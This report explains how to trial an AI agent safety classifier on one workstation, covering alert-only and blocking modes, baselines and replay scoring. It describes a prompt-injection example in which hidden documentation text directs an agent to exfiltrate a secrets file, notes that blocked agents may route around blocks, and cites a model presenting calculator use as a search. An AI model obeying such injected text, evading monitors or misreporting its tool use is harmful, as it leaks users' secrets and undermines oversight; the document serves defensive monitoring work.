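# Testing an AI safety classifier on one machine before wider deployment

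## What a single-machine canary is and what it can answer

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm or policy violations. Some of these classifiers now run on ordinary work computers because AI agents work there. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls other software on a person's behalf. A single-machine canary is a cautious way to introduce such a classifier. A team runs it on one computer for a few weeks, letting it raise alerts but not stop anything, and watches the results before deciding what to do about the other computers.

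Suppose a company has 50 developer workstations, each running a coding agent, and a classifier could score 400 of each agent's actions per working day. The security team has a classifier, or detector for short, that did well in offline tests but has never run on live work. If the team lets it block actions on every machine at once, one badly set threshold could interrupt 50 people. But the detector catches nothing while it stays in the lab, so the team wants to try it on one endpoint, meaning a laptop, workstation or server that can run it.

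That endpoint is the canary, the machine that receives the detector first. For 20 working days it runs without the detector and only collects telemetry, the records a machine produces about its own activity, such as agent tool calls, processes, network connections, errors and delays. The telemetry from those 20 days covers about 8,000 agent actions and forms the canary's own baseline. For the next 20 working days the detector runs on the canary in alert-only mode, where it scores live activity and notifies a human reviewer but cannot block or change anything. The other 49 workstations are passive machines, which record the same telemetry throughout but run no live detector. Before anyone reads the live data, the team writes an expansion rule that sets the conditions for installing the detector on more machines, keeping it only on the canary or removing it.

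Few published studies cover exactly this procedure. The closest practical document is Microsoft's setup guide for a detector of attacks on coding agents, which includes the commands to turn it on for a single device. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes one host on which a detector moved from silent logging to paging a human, though it checks the text AI agents deliver to their user, not the commands they run. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector at Uber that reached over 7,200 hosts. Much of the rest has to come from ordinary software releases, where engineers have used canaries for years.

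### From activity to alerts

Microsoft's detector inspects an agent's work when the user submits a prompt, just before the agent calls a tool, and just after the tool returns its result. It does this through hooks, which are points where coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI let an outside program see what they are doing and intervene. The detector targets prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent will read. In Microsoft's example, an agent fetches a project's documentation, where hidden text tells it to read a local file of secrets and post the contents to an outside address.

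Conventional endpoint security software monitors files, processes and network connections. Li and colleagues point out that it records a file write but not the prompt that led to it. Their sensor rebuilds whole agent sessions from the logs that coding agents keep on disk, including the user's prompt, the agent's intermediate reasoning, its tool calls and the packages on the machine. Reading an SSH key (a login credential) and making a web request are both routine on a developer's computer, but they look suspicious when the session record shows that the user only asked for a summary of a support ticket.

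Giving a classifier more input can make it perform worse. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile text tends to arrive in them. When Anthropic included both, performance on its test set fell.

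Whatever its input, the detector typically gives each action a score, and a threshold determines which scores raise an alert. With a threshold of 0.8, an action that scores 0.93 raises an alert and one that scores 0.61 does not. Some designs use two thresholds. One detector that Li and colleagues ran for comparison classifies an action as harmful if its similarity to known attack patterns is 0.8 or more and benign if it is 0.5 or less. It sends anything in between to a slower model. Other designs don't show a score. Anthropic's classifier gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length about the actions it has flagged.

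Setting the threshold means balancing false alerts against missed harmful actions. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the detector flags, and recall is the share of harmful actions that it flags. Anthropic's quick filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5% on its employees' real traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions. Adding the slower check cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, a recall of 83%. On the example canary, with nearly all of the 400 daily actions harmless, those rates would mean about 34 false alerts a day from the quick filter and fewer than two from the full system, a number a reviewer could manage. The reviewer will mostly notice precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which depends on both the detector and how much harmful activity there is.

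### Passive, shadow, alert-only and blocking

The same detector can have very different consequences depending on the mode it runs in. In shadow mode, which is between a passive machine and alert-only mode, the detector scores live activity but only logs its verdicts, so nobody receives a notice.

| Mode | What the detector scores | Who gets a notice | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing live; the machine only records telemetry | Nobody | The recorder can slow the machine or lose records |
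| Shadow | Live activity | Nobody; verdicts go to a log | As above, and the detector can crash, use up memory or delay the agent |
| Alert-only | Live activity | A human reviewer | As above, and false alarms can use up the reviewer's time and trust |
| Blocking | Live activity, before each action takes effect | The reviewer, and usually the user and the agent | As above, and harmless work can stop |

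Published sources do not name these modes consistently. Microsoft offers Disabled, Audit and Block. Audit lets the action continue but raises an alert for investigation, so it is a form of alert-only mode, although Microsoft marks those alerts "Informational" so that analysts do not treat them as active threats. Wu calls the later stage of his deployment "enforcing", but the detector there only affects quality scores and pages a human, so in this report's terms it never went beyond alert-only. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "shadow mode" as the table does, for a stage in which a new control policy logs what it would have done while the existing controller still acts. It places this stage after offline tests and before a limited canary.

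Wu's shadow stage proved useful on its first production run, when a rule meant to catch filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeat. If the detector had already been paging a human, the same false alarm would have come back every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the next 26 days were quiet.

The example fleet has no live shadow stage, but replay scoring provides some of the same benefit. The team runs the frozen detector over the recorded baseline and sees which alerts it would have raised. Replay cannot show whether the live detector slows the machine, since the work has already happened. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a similar live technique for servers called traffic teeing, in which engineers send a copy of real traffic to the new version and discard its responses.

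Blocking classifiers are already in everyday use, which is one argument against using a classifier only for alerts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's classifier became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. In the company's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Another argument is that in alert-only mode, the reviewer learns of an action after it has happened. Li and colleagues found that a leaked credential had often already left the company by the time their system surfaced it.

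These are good reasons to leave alert-only mode eventually, but weaker reasons to skip it. The 89% figure comes from a classifier that Anthropic had spent months testing and correcting, and it was measured on commands planted in a test environment. The example team's detector has no such testing history. Wrong blocks are also less disruptive in Anthropic's system than they might be elsewhere. A blocked agent usually looks for another route, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over approvals. If a new detector simply killed the process, each false positive would be far more disruptive.

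### More machines or more authority

A team that is satisfied with the canary can widen the trial by adding machines in the same mode, or by giving the detector more authority on the machine it already has. People often call both "rolling out", but they carry different risks. Adding machines multiplies the alerts and exposes the detector to work that the canary did not cover. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the example canary produces 1.6 false alerts a day and the whole fleet would produce 80, which changes the reviewer's job even though the detector is the same. Adding authority doesn't change the number of mistakes, but each one interrupts a task instead of taking a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

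Microsoft treats wider deployment and blocking as separate steps. It recommends running audit mode on a small set of devices, reviewing alerts for one to two weeks, and then extending audit mode to further groups of devices before switching to blocking. For an older family of fixed security rules, it similarly suggests about 30 days in audit mode and, in large organisations, deployment in expanding "rings" of devices.

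Developers can also give a detector more authority without adding machines. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports on a detector called Nous that ran in shadow mode beside an existing rule-based system for a little over 11 days and 30,204 calls. Its developers then made it the primary interceptor, with no alert-only stage in between. They observed no regressions afterwards, but the evidence for the promotion was thin because the system's own developer had reviewed the disputed cases knowing what Nous had decided. Adding machines and authority at the same time would be worse still, since a team that saw more complaints could not tell which change had caused them. Security software released to every machine at once can also fail on all of them, as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed.

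### Where the comparison with software releases breaks down

Google defines canarying as deploying a change to only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating the result. The changed part is the canary, and the rest of the service is the control. In Google's example, a new release that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic causes an overall error rate of 1%. The example fleet has 50 workstations, so even a detector that ruined every action on a single-machine canary would affect only 2% of the fleet.

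A canary evaluation is comparative. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's automated system for evaluating canaries, which answers the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" The system does not determine whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. The comparison can be between whole machines, as when engineers test a new operating-system kernel, which is close to testing a detector on a workstation.

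For a detector, this comparison can reveal side effects such as errors and delays, but not whether the alerts are correct. The team can compare the canary's errors and delays with those on the passive machines and with the canary's own baseline, although a before-and-after comparison is weak on its own because other things also change over time. The passive machines raise no alerts to compare against. Even if they did, a machine with twice as many alerts might have a worse detector or twice as many real problems, so somebody has to read the alerts and judge whether they are correct.

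A broken web server tends to return error codes or slow down, but a detector can run without errors and still be wrong. Wu lists ten such silent failures in the detector's own operation. In one, the program could not find the production job list, fell back to a different location and scanned three disabled jobs for five days, while its daily log showed success. The detector's ordinary operation revealed none of the ten. People found most of them by auditing the code or reading the detector's output sceptically.

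Harmful actions are also rare. Google's service needs at least five minutes of data to judge a canary, which is feasible because a busy server handles many requests in that time. Anthropic's engineers used coding agents daily, but the company had gathered only 52 real dangerous actions to test its classifier on. Li and colleagues found that credential and data leaks occurred relatively often at Uber but that other kinds of attack were "exceedingly rare". If one agent action in 10,000 were harmful, the example canary's 8,000 live actions would include fewer than one harmful action on average.

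### Four questions, and how far one machine goes

The trial has to address four questions:

1. Does the detector run?
2. Does it disturb the machine?
3. Are its alerts right?
4. Will the other machines behave alike?

A single machine works well for testing whether the detector runs, provided the team checks the whole path from an action to the reviewer's screen. One machine was enough to expose most of Wu's failures. The program that launched the detector never loaded the file containing its mode setting, so switching it from shadow to "on" would have changed nothing. Wu found this by checking the switch before using it. On the first day after the switch, the detector's verdicts reached the list of problems only after the scoring step had read it. According to the report, the verdicts affected the scores, but the scores stayed exactly the same.

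A canary is also a good test of whether the detector disturbs the machine, at least for that machine's hardware and workload. The effect depends heavily on whether the agent has to wait. The sensor that Li and colleagues built runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average, which nobody would notice. Their detector took an average of 18.5 seconds per task on their benchmark, which is harmless if the analysis happens afterwards but hard to tolerate if the agent must pause for it. Microsoft describes the delay from its inline checks as minimal but gives no figure, so a team would do well to measure it.

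A single-machine canary can help a team learn why the detector raises false alerts. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would produce about 32 false alerts in 20 working days, enough for a reviewer to learn what typically triggers them. At Uber, analysts judged 34% of alerts to be true and 49% to be false, with the false ones coming largely from sessions with large, complicated codebases. The remaining 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. A team can begin to see patterns like these on one machine. It cannot learn much about recall there, because harmful actions may never occur during the trial and nobody reviews the actions that raised no alert. If the detector raises no alerts at all, the team cannot calculate precision either. Wu's detector raised none in 12 days of live operation, and Wu reported its precision as undefined, having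 committed beforehand not to present a lack of alerts as success.

The canary's data are least informative about the other 49 machines. Its developer may work in one language on one small project, while a colleague's agent works all day in the kind of sprawling codebase that caused false alarms at Uber. Running the canary for more days on the same workstation would not fix this. Telemetry from the passive machines helps because it shows how closely their work resembles the canary's, and replay scoring over that telemetry shows which alerts the frozen detector would have raised there. Replay scoring cannot show how running the detector live would affect those machines.

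## Choosing the machine and switching on alert-only mode

The team should choose the canary carefully, because a difference between it and the passive machines may come from the machines themselves rather than the detector. Google's examples are machines that are overloaded, sit on a congested part of the network or run a different operating-system kernel. A good detector could look slow on any of them.

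DLPTest's *How to Deploy Endpoint DLP* is a guide to installing data loss prevention, software that checks whether sensitive data is leaving a company's computers. Its author works for a vendor of such software, though most of the advice would apply to any product. The guide recommends starting with 1 to 5% of the fleet. One workstation in 50 is within that range, but the guide also recommends that the first group include every major operating-system version, every hardware generation and every business unit. A single machine can't do that, so the team should record which of these its canary covers and which it leaves out.

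### Which machine goes first

A typical machine is usually the best choice. In the example fleet, that means a workstation with the most common hardware, operating system and kind of work, whose agent takes about 400 actions a day. Its alerts are the best available guide to what a reviewer would receive from the other machines. However, it won't reveal problems that occur only on unusual machines. DLPTest warns that endpoint agents can conflict with virtual machines, container software, code-signing tools and large code editors, and a typical workstation may have only some of these.

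A busy machine produces evidence faster. If its agent took 1,200 actions a day, a false positive rate of 0.4% would yield about 96 false alerts over 20 working days, compared with 32 on the example canary. Delays are also easier to find there because, as Google notes, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. But a heavy user is often unusual, so the mix of alerts may not resemble anyone else's, and a crash would interrupt more work.

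A low-risk machine, such as a spare laptop with no access to customer data, limits the damage if the detector misbehaves, but it may also give the detector almost nothing to score. *Harbormaster* (Sharma, 2026) describes an extreme case of this problem in a system that scores ships' position reports for suspicious movements. The system was designed to raise a new model's share of the traffic in steps from 5% to 100%, and to return all of it to the old model if errors surged. But the live endpoint could hold only one version of the model, so the gradual rollout moved no live traffic. Sharma instead tested it with a synthetic drill that reported a fault at the 25% step. The rollback worked, but the drill did not test whether the system would have noticed a real fault. Similarly, running a detector on an idle laptop could show the team that it installs and starts, but very little about its alerts.

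The detector team's machine is the most convenient choice because its owner can read the error logs and reinstall the software at once. DLPTest puts IT and security staff in the first group after the pilot because they tolerate disruption and give detailed feedback. But they don't represent other developers well. An agent that helps to build a detector may handle sample attacks all day, and the detector would correctly flag them even though no real attack is happening. The owner also knows what triggers the detector and may be the person who judges its alerts. The team's machine is more useful for fixing installation faults before the trial starts.

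DLPTest also advises against asking for volunteers, who tend to be friendly to security. A volunteer may put up with a delay that would annoy everyone else.

### Why an unusual month is misleading

If the team picks the machine that had the most errors last month, that machine will probably have fewer errors next month whether or not it gets a detector. This effect is called regression to the mean, which *Regression to the mean* (2005) describes as natural variation in repeated data that can look like real change. An extreme month usually reflects both the machine's usual error rate and some bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat in full.

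Say the 50 workstations average 400 failed tool calls a month, with a standard deviation of 100, and the correlation between one month's counts and the next is 0.5. The noisiest of 50 machines would typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, at 625. If *x* is that machine's count, *μ* the fleet average and *ρ* the correlation, its expected count next month is:

*μ* + *ρ*(*x* − *μ*) = 400 + 0.5 × (625 − 400) ≈ 513

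This 18% fall would happen even without the detector, and it could easily hide an increase in errors that the detector caused. If the team instead picked a machine because it had just had an unusually quiet month, the count would probably rise, and the team might withdraw a harmless detector.

The effect can be much larger than this. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, studied chronically ill members of a health plan during two years when no programme was trying to reduce their costs. The most expensive fifth averaged between $20,000 and $27,000 in the first year, depending on their illness, and between $7,000 and $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth rose from less than $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

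The formula above assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, but counts of errors or alerts often do not. In a skewed sample of health scores, Linden found an actual shift of 8.3 points where the standard calculation predicted 3.4. A team can use the formula to estimate how serious the problem might be, but shouldn't rely on subtracting that estimate to correct the results.

It is better to avoid the problem when choosing the machine. The team can decide which machines qualify using features that rarely change, such as operating system, hardware and type of work, and then pick one of them at random. If activity matters, the team should average it over several months. In the example, a machine that averaged 625 failed calls over three months would fall only to about 569 if each month's luck is independent. Those months must also come before the 20-day baseline, because otherwise the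 unusual month that got the machine chosen also becomes the standard for judging it.

The same mistake can happen when choosing passive machines for comparison. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* points out that matching groups on their earlier outcomes sometimes creates bias. For example, a canary that always has about 600 failed calls a month might be matched with passive machines that reached 600 once by chance. The next month, the passive machines fall back while the canary stays near 600, and the difference is wrongly attributed to the detector.

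### What to freeze and record

Once the team has chosen a machine, it has to hold the detector still. If the threshold changes on day 12, the 20 live days become two shorter trials. The team should record these items before switching on and check them again at the end:

| Item | What to record | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detector model | The exact version, not a label such as "latest" | Give the same action a different score |
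| Threshold | Its value, or both values if there are two | Add or remove alerts while behaviour stays the same |
| Prompt | The full instructions, if the detector is a language model, and any list of rules | Change what counts as harmful |
| Telemetry schema | Field names, units and the definition of each count | Leave a field empty or make two periods incomparable |
| Agent version | The versions of the coding agent and of the monitoring software | Add or remove the events that the detector sees |

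Parts of the canary's configuration can change without anyone touching the machine. For example, Lumen, a product from the security company Wazuh, inspects the prompts and responses of AI tools. An administrator can edit a Lumen policy in place, and every computer that uses it picks up the new version at its next check-in, without a restart. The canary therefore needs its own copy of the policy. The coding agent's version also matters because the detector depends on the agent's hooks. Wazuh's *Install the agent* specifies a minimum version of Claude Code for those hooks on Windows.

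Counts need to be defined with the same care, because two people could otherwise count the same day's alerts and get different answers. In Lumen, every inspected prompt or response creates an "interaction", and one that matches a detector also appears as a "finding". According to Wazuh's *First findings*, the daily total leaves out repeats of text that Lumen has already reported in a conversation, but the list of findings includes them unless the user hides them.

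The team should also check that the live detector receives its input in the same form as in offline tests. In another of Sharma's synthetic drills, a model with a bug in its live input encoding passed the offline test, but its scores differed from the existing model's on the same inputs by an average of 0.61, when the limit was 0.05. The example team has no existing model to compare with, but it can score a few recorded actions both by replay and through the live path, and check that the scores match.

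Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, so the team should not try out a new code editor or backup program on the same workstation. If the machine needs an urgent security update, the team should note the time, rerun its test events and analyse the days before and after the update separately.

### Two settings before anything is blocked

A detector in alert-only mode may be one wrong click away from blocking. Lumen's design makes that less likely. Wazuh's *What is Lumen?* lists three possible actions: Log records an interaction and lets it pass, Redact removes the matching text, and Block stops the request or response. Each rule in a policy specifies one of these, but the computer also has its own mode, either Monitoring or Enforcing. As Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce* explains, Lumen acts only when both settings allow it:

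| | Computer in Monitoring | Computer in Enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set to Log | Records only | Records only |
| Rule set to Redact or Block | Records, and notes the action the rule called for | Redacts or blocks |

A new installation starts in the top left corner. When a computer's mode prevents a stricter rule from taking effect, a status command reports this, and each finding records both the actual mode and the intended action. Lumen's Monitoring mode counts as alert-only if somebody watches the console or receives notices from it, and as shadow mode otherwise.

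Setting every rule to Log and the computer to Monitoring is the safest configuration, but it makes Lumen's 24-hour count of interactions the policy would have blocked always zero. To get a useful count, the team must set some rules to Block and rely on Monitoring mode alone to prevent blocking. That is unsafe on agents at version 2.10.0 or earlier, where four of Lumen's collectors, including the one for Claude Code, would still redact or block in Monitoring mode. For a first trial, leaving every rule at Log seems wiser. A shortcut changes both settings at once. It asks for confirmation, but the team should still restrict who can use it.

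Tetragon's *Enforcement Mode* describes a similar separation, in which an operator can turn off a policy's enforcement without editing the policy. But defaults differ between products. In the software library documented in docs.rs' *EnforcementMode*, a policy that omits the mode defaults to Enforce, so a team should never assume that leaving a setting blank is the cautious option.

### The switch-on procedure

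The team should do the following before the 20 live days begin, and keep the resulting test alerts out of the trial's data.

1. Confirm that the passive machines log the same fields. Take an ordinary action, such as reading a file, and compare its record on the canary with its record on each passive machine, including units, clock times and empty fields. The detector's own scores will exist only on the canary, so store them separately.

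2. Enable the detector and read its settings back from the canary itself. Lumen's installer finishes by reporting whether the computer has connected. This doesn't prove that every detector is running, because Lumen skips any detector that no rule refers to. In Wu's deployment the mode switch was never connected at all.

3. Send harmless events that must raise an alert. Wazuh's *CLI reference* includes a command that checks a piece of text containing a dummy cloud-access key. That tests the detection engine, but not the route from the coding agent to the engine, so the team should also have the agent read a file with a dummy key in it. Each route that the detector covers needs its own test event. (These events can later help to estimate recall, but here they only test the connection.)

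4. Confirm that the alert reaches a person. An entry in a database is not enough. The reviewer should reply with the time of the alert and what it was about, and a substitute should do the same if the reviewer takes days off.

5. Confirm that nothing was blocked. Check that the agent received the dummy key unaltered and finished its task. Then search the session for refusals, since an agent may work around a block without the user noticing. In Wazuh's *mcp proxy*, for instance, a model whose tool result Lumen has blocked receives a message beginning "Blocked by Lumen policy" in place of the result.

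6. Test the off switch. Turn the detector off, repeat the test event in a new session, and make sure that no alert arrives, the coding agent still works and the telemetry continues. Then turn it on again and repeat the event once more.

These steps are meant to catch silent failures like Wu's. Sharma's system had some too. For a time, its cloud service kept only one position report per ship, but its detector for gaps in a ship's track needed at least three earlier reports, so the detector never ran. Every request still returned a success code. The system also had an alarm meant to wake a sleeping model, but it monitored a measurement that didn't exist. The alarm didn't go off for more than 15 minutes while work piled up, and only a live test revealed the fault.

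Returning a detector to Monitoring leaves it running and only stops it from acting, which an alert-only detector wasn't doing anyway. The team therefore needs a separate off switch that stops the program and undoes its changes to the machine. Wazuh's *Local proxy & autoconfig* includes a "revert" command for this. Lumen can route a coding agent's traffic through a proxy, a local program that passes requests on to the model provider. One method first checks that the proxy is healthy. Another writes the proxy's address into Claude Code's settings file, where that check isn't possible, so Wazuh leaves this method off by default. If the proxy stopped, Claude Code could lose its connection to the model even though no rule had blocked anything.

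### How alert-only mode can still change the machine

The detector uses processor time even when it can't block. According to Wazuh's *Endpoint agent*, Lumen runs a background service, proxies and a detection engine on each computer, and starts a new process for every event from Claude Code's hooks. With one hook before and one after each tool call, the example canary's 400 daily actions would start 800 processes, even with enforcement off. WatchGuard's *Configure Audit Mode* cautions customers against using audit mode to fix slow computers, because all the underlying protection stays active and only the response changes.

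DLPTest suggests limits of 5% average processor use and 300 megabytes of memory. For the comparison, the team should measure the detector's own processor time. Google points out that total processor load is a noisy measure because it also rises when unrelated programs are busy.

The agent waits for each of Lumen's verdicts, which Wazuh claims take only single-digit milliseconds. At 9 milliseconds each, 800 checks would add about 7 seconds a day, which no developer would notice. But this is the vendor's own figure and covers only the verdict. A two-second delay on each of the 400 actions would add more than 13 minutes a day, so the team should time whole tool calls with the detector on and off.

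People are harder to measure because they may change their behavior when they know they are being monitored. A developer who knows that a reviewer may read the alerts might stop pasting passwords into prompts, or move personal questions to another device. A curious developer might try to set off the detector. These reactions would lower or raise the number of alerts, so the count would not reflect how the detector performs once everyone is used to it. Some products make users even more aware of the monitoring by notifying them of each detection, as WatchGuard's audit mode does.

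The team can reduce this problem by telling the canary's user about the whole trial before the baseline starts, including the date when the detector goes on, so that the user knows about the monitoring in both periods. This isn't a complete fix, because knowing that review is coming is different from being reviewed. Not telling the user would give cleaner data, but it would mean secretly reading someone's work.

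Reviewers also affect what happens on the machine when they act on alerts. Suppose an alert shows an agent copying a live credential into a public file. The reviewer calls the developer, who replaces the credential and rewrites the agent's instructions, and similar alerts stop. This improves security, but the remaining days of the test no longer show what the detector would have found without the intervention. Reviewers should still act on real danger, even if it affects the data. The team should agree beforehand on when reviewers will step in, and it should record the time and effect of every intervention.

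### Notice to users and retention of prompts

All 50 users need notice because the 49 passive machines also record prompts and tool calls. DLPTest suggests a short message explaining what the company is installing and why, what it collects, when it will arrive and how to get help. The message should come from someone the staff trust, not an anonymous IT address. For this trial, it should also explain who can read the prompts, when the company will delete them and that the detector cannot block anything. DLPTest also recommends a reminder when the software becomes active. It would be better to send this to all 50 users on switch-on day, because reminding only the canary's user could change that person's behaviour just as alert-only mode starts.

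Human resources and legal staff should approve the data collection first. According to DLPTest, this is a requirement in most jurisdictions. The details vary, so the team needs advice for the places where its users work.

Over 40 working days, the example fleet would record 800,000 agent actions, and a reviewer would read only the few that raised alerts. Prompts can contain passwords, customer records and private remarks. Lumen replaces each matched value with a masked label before storing it, which keeps a detected password out of the findings. In Monitoring mode, however, the prompt still goes to the model provider as the user typed it, including any password.

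Masking also interferes with replay scoring. If the baseline contains a label in place of a password, the frozen detector may find nothing to flag, and the replay will show too few alerts. The team could keep the original text encrypted, give access only to the people running the trial, and delete the text after the replay. It would then keep the scores, counts, reviewers' decisions and any flagged text needed for an investigation. The team should set the deletion date before recording begins, leaving enough time after the last live day to check the alerts and apply the expansion rule.

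## Recording the machine's own baseline

In the 20 working days before switch-on, the team records three baselines that are easy to confuse. The machine-health baseline covers delays, errors and load. The activity baseline covers how many actions the agent takes, and of what kinds. The alert baseline covers what the frozen detector would have flagged if it had been running. If the canary raises twice as many alerts in the live period as the team expected from the alert baseline, the detector may be behaving differently on live data, or the developer may have moved to a task that needs many more shell commands. The team can only tell these explanations apart if it has recorded activity separately.

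| Baseline | What to record | How to express it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine health | Time per tool call, failed calls, crashes, processor and memory use | Median and 95th percentile for times; failures per 1,000 calls |
| Activity | File reads, edits, shell commands, web requests, package installs | Actions per working day, and each kind's share of the total |
| Alerts | Actions that the frozen detector flags in replay | Alerts per 1,000 actions, overall and for each kind of action |

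### Rates, medians and full weeks

In the example, the frozen detector flags 8 of the canary's 8,000 baseline actions, or 1 per 1,000. If the developer takes a week off during the live period, the agent will take only 6,000 actions and might trigger 6 alerts, which is a quarter fewer than in the baseline but the same rate.

An overall alert rate can still predict the wrong number of alerts if the mix of work changes. Suppose 6 of the 8 alerts came from 2,000 shell commands and the other 2 from 6,000 actions of other kinds. If the live period has 4,000 shell commands and 4,000 other actions, the same detector should raise about 13 alerts. A team with only the overall rate would expect 8 and might blame the detector for the extra alerts.

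Times need different treatment because they are heavily skewed. If nine tool calls take 0.2 seconds each and a tenth runs a test suite for 30 seconds, the average is about 3.2 seconds, though no call took close to that long. The team should record the median, which is 0.2 seconds in this example, and the 95th percentile, the time that 95% of calls stay under, because a detector that delays only some calls could leave the median unchanged. More extreme percentiles are less reliable because they depend on fewer calls, such as the slowest eight of 8,000 for the 99.9th percentile.

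Work also varies by weekday and time of day, so the team should compare Mondays with Mondays and mornings with mornings. This works well for delays and activity but not for alerts, because four Monday mornings contain only about 800 actions, which would be expected to produce less than one alert. For alerts, the team should compare the two periods as a whole, with the same number of each weekday in both.

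Even four full weeks can leave out important days. A baseline from Monday 1 June to Friday 26 June 2026 stops before the end of the month, and a live period starting the following Monday would include it. If the company's month-end scripts touch customer records, alerts would rise in the first two days even if the switch-on had no effect. *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that carry scientific data, where a security baseline must account for legitimate peaks in advance to avoid flagging valid transfers as attacks. The simplest solution is to record for longer. The detector isn't running yet, so an extra fortnight requires little except time and storage. If release days come only once a quarter, the team can mark them in advance and analyse them separately.

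### How replay scoring works

To produce the alert baseline, the team takes the recorded actions in their original order and rebuilds the input the live detector would have received for each one. It runs the frozen detector on these inputs, applies the same threshold and the same rules for merging duplicate alerts, and counts the resulting alerts. The team does the same for the 49 passive machines to get a fleet average.

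Rebuilding the input is the difficult part, because some information exists only at the moment of the action. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector that finds unapproved AI agents on Windows computers, partly by checking which company's servers a program connects to. When several companies share the same servers, the detector needs more than the address. It also needs the name, which Windows keeps in a temporary store for only one to five minutes. If the telemetry had saved only the address, a replay would miss connections that the live detector could identify, just as it would miss masked passwords, and the alert baseline would be too low.

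A replay can also give the detector information that it would not have had live. If a detector scores commands before they run, their output is not yet available, but the recorded session contains it. If the team passes the whole record to the detector, the replay may flag actions that the live detector would have allowed. Outside information can cause the same problem. For example, a list of malicious software packages downloaded today may include one that nobody had reported when the agent installed it.

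Small differences in how log records are encoded can greatly change a detector's measured performance. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five intrusion detectors that turn system logs into a graph of processes, files and network connections. When only the rule for deciding whether two log entries refer to the same process or connection was varied, one detector's AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. AUC measures how well a detector ranks malicious items above harmless ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a team's replay script encodes process names differently from the live detector, the test results may not reflect how the live detector performs.

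### How well replayed traffic predicts live rates

The most detailed evidence on this comes from OpenAI, which uses a related method to forecast how a new language model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader measured how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real traffic and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

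The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were fairly good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the example team's replay were equally accurate, a forecast of 8 alerts would typically mean an actual count between 5 and 12.

However, the researchers also tested a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. It helped most where behaviour had changed, doing better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The example team has no earlier detector to copy a rate from, so its simple forecast is the false positive rate from the offline tests. It should write down both forecasts before switching the detector on, then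 check which was closer.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find out why, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Users' requests were then the same in the simulation and in reality, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation itself. This simulation error turned out to be the main source of the largest errors, and without it the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5.

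The example team can run the same check after the first live week by replaying those five days, about 2,000 actions, and comparing the result with the live detector's alerts. If the live detector raised 6 alerts and the replay reproduces only 2 of them, the telemetry probably lacks data that the live detector uses, and the baseline figure of 8 is probably too low as well. If the replay reproduces all 6, the recording is sound, and the increase over the 2 alerts expected from the baseline comes from different work or from chance.

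Replay scoring is in one way easier than what OpenAI did, because the example team only has to score actions that have already happened. OpenAI had to generate new behaviour, which for coding agents meant using another language model to imitate tool responses. The team would lose this advantage if the detector started blocking actions, since a blocked agent would then do something that isn't in the recording.

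But OpenAI also had far more data than the canary's baseline, which has only 8,000 actions, and even so it does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not fully prospective. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before the release, but the main results use a revised set that they filed six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

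Their findings also affect when to record the baseline. They sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have predicted better. For the typical category, misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The canary's baseline recording should therefore continue until the classifier is switched on. Older telemetry would be a poor substitute, even if there were more of it.

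### One machine's history or the fleet's

Normal activity differs enormously between machines, so an average for all 50 workstations would be a poor baseline for the canary, though it would take less work. For *Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection* (2009), Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues recorded five weeks of network traffic on 350 employees' computers at a large company, nearly all of them laptops. They counted events such as new connections in 15-minute windows and found each computer's 99th percentile, the count that it exceeded in only 1% of windows. For one type of connection, this ranged from about 50 on the quietest computers to 7,000 on the busiest.

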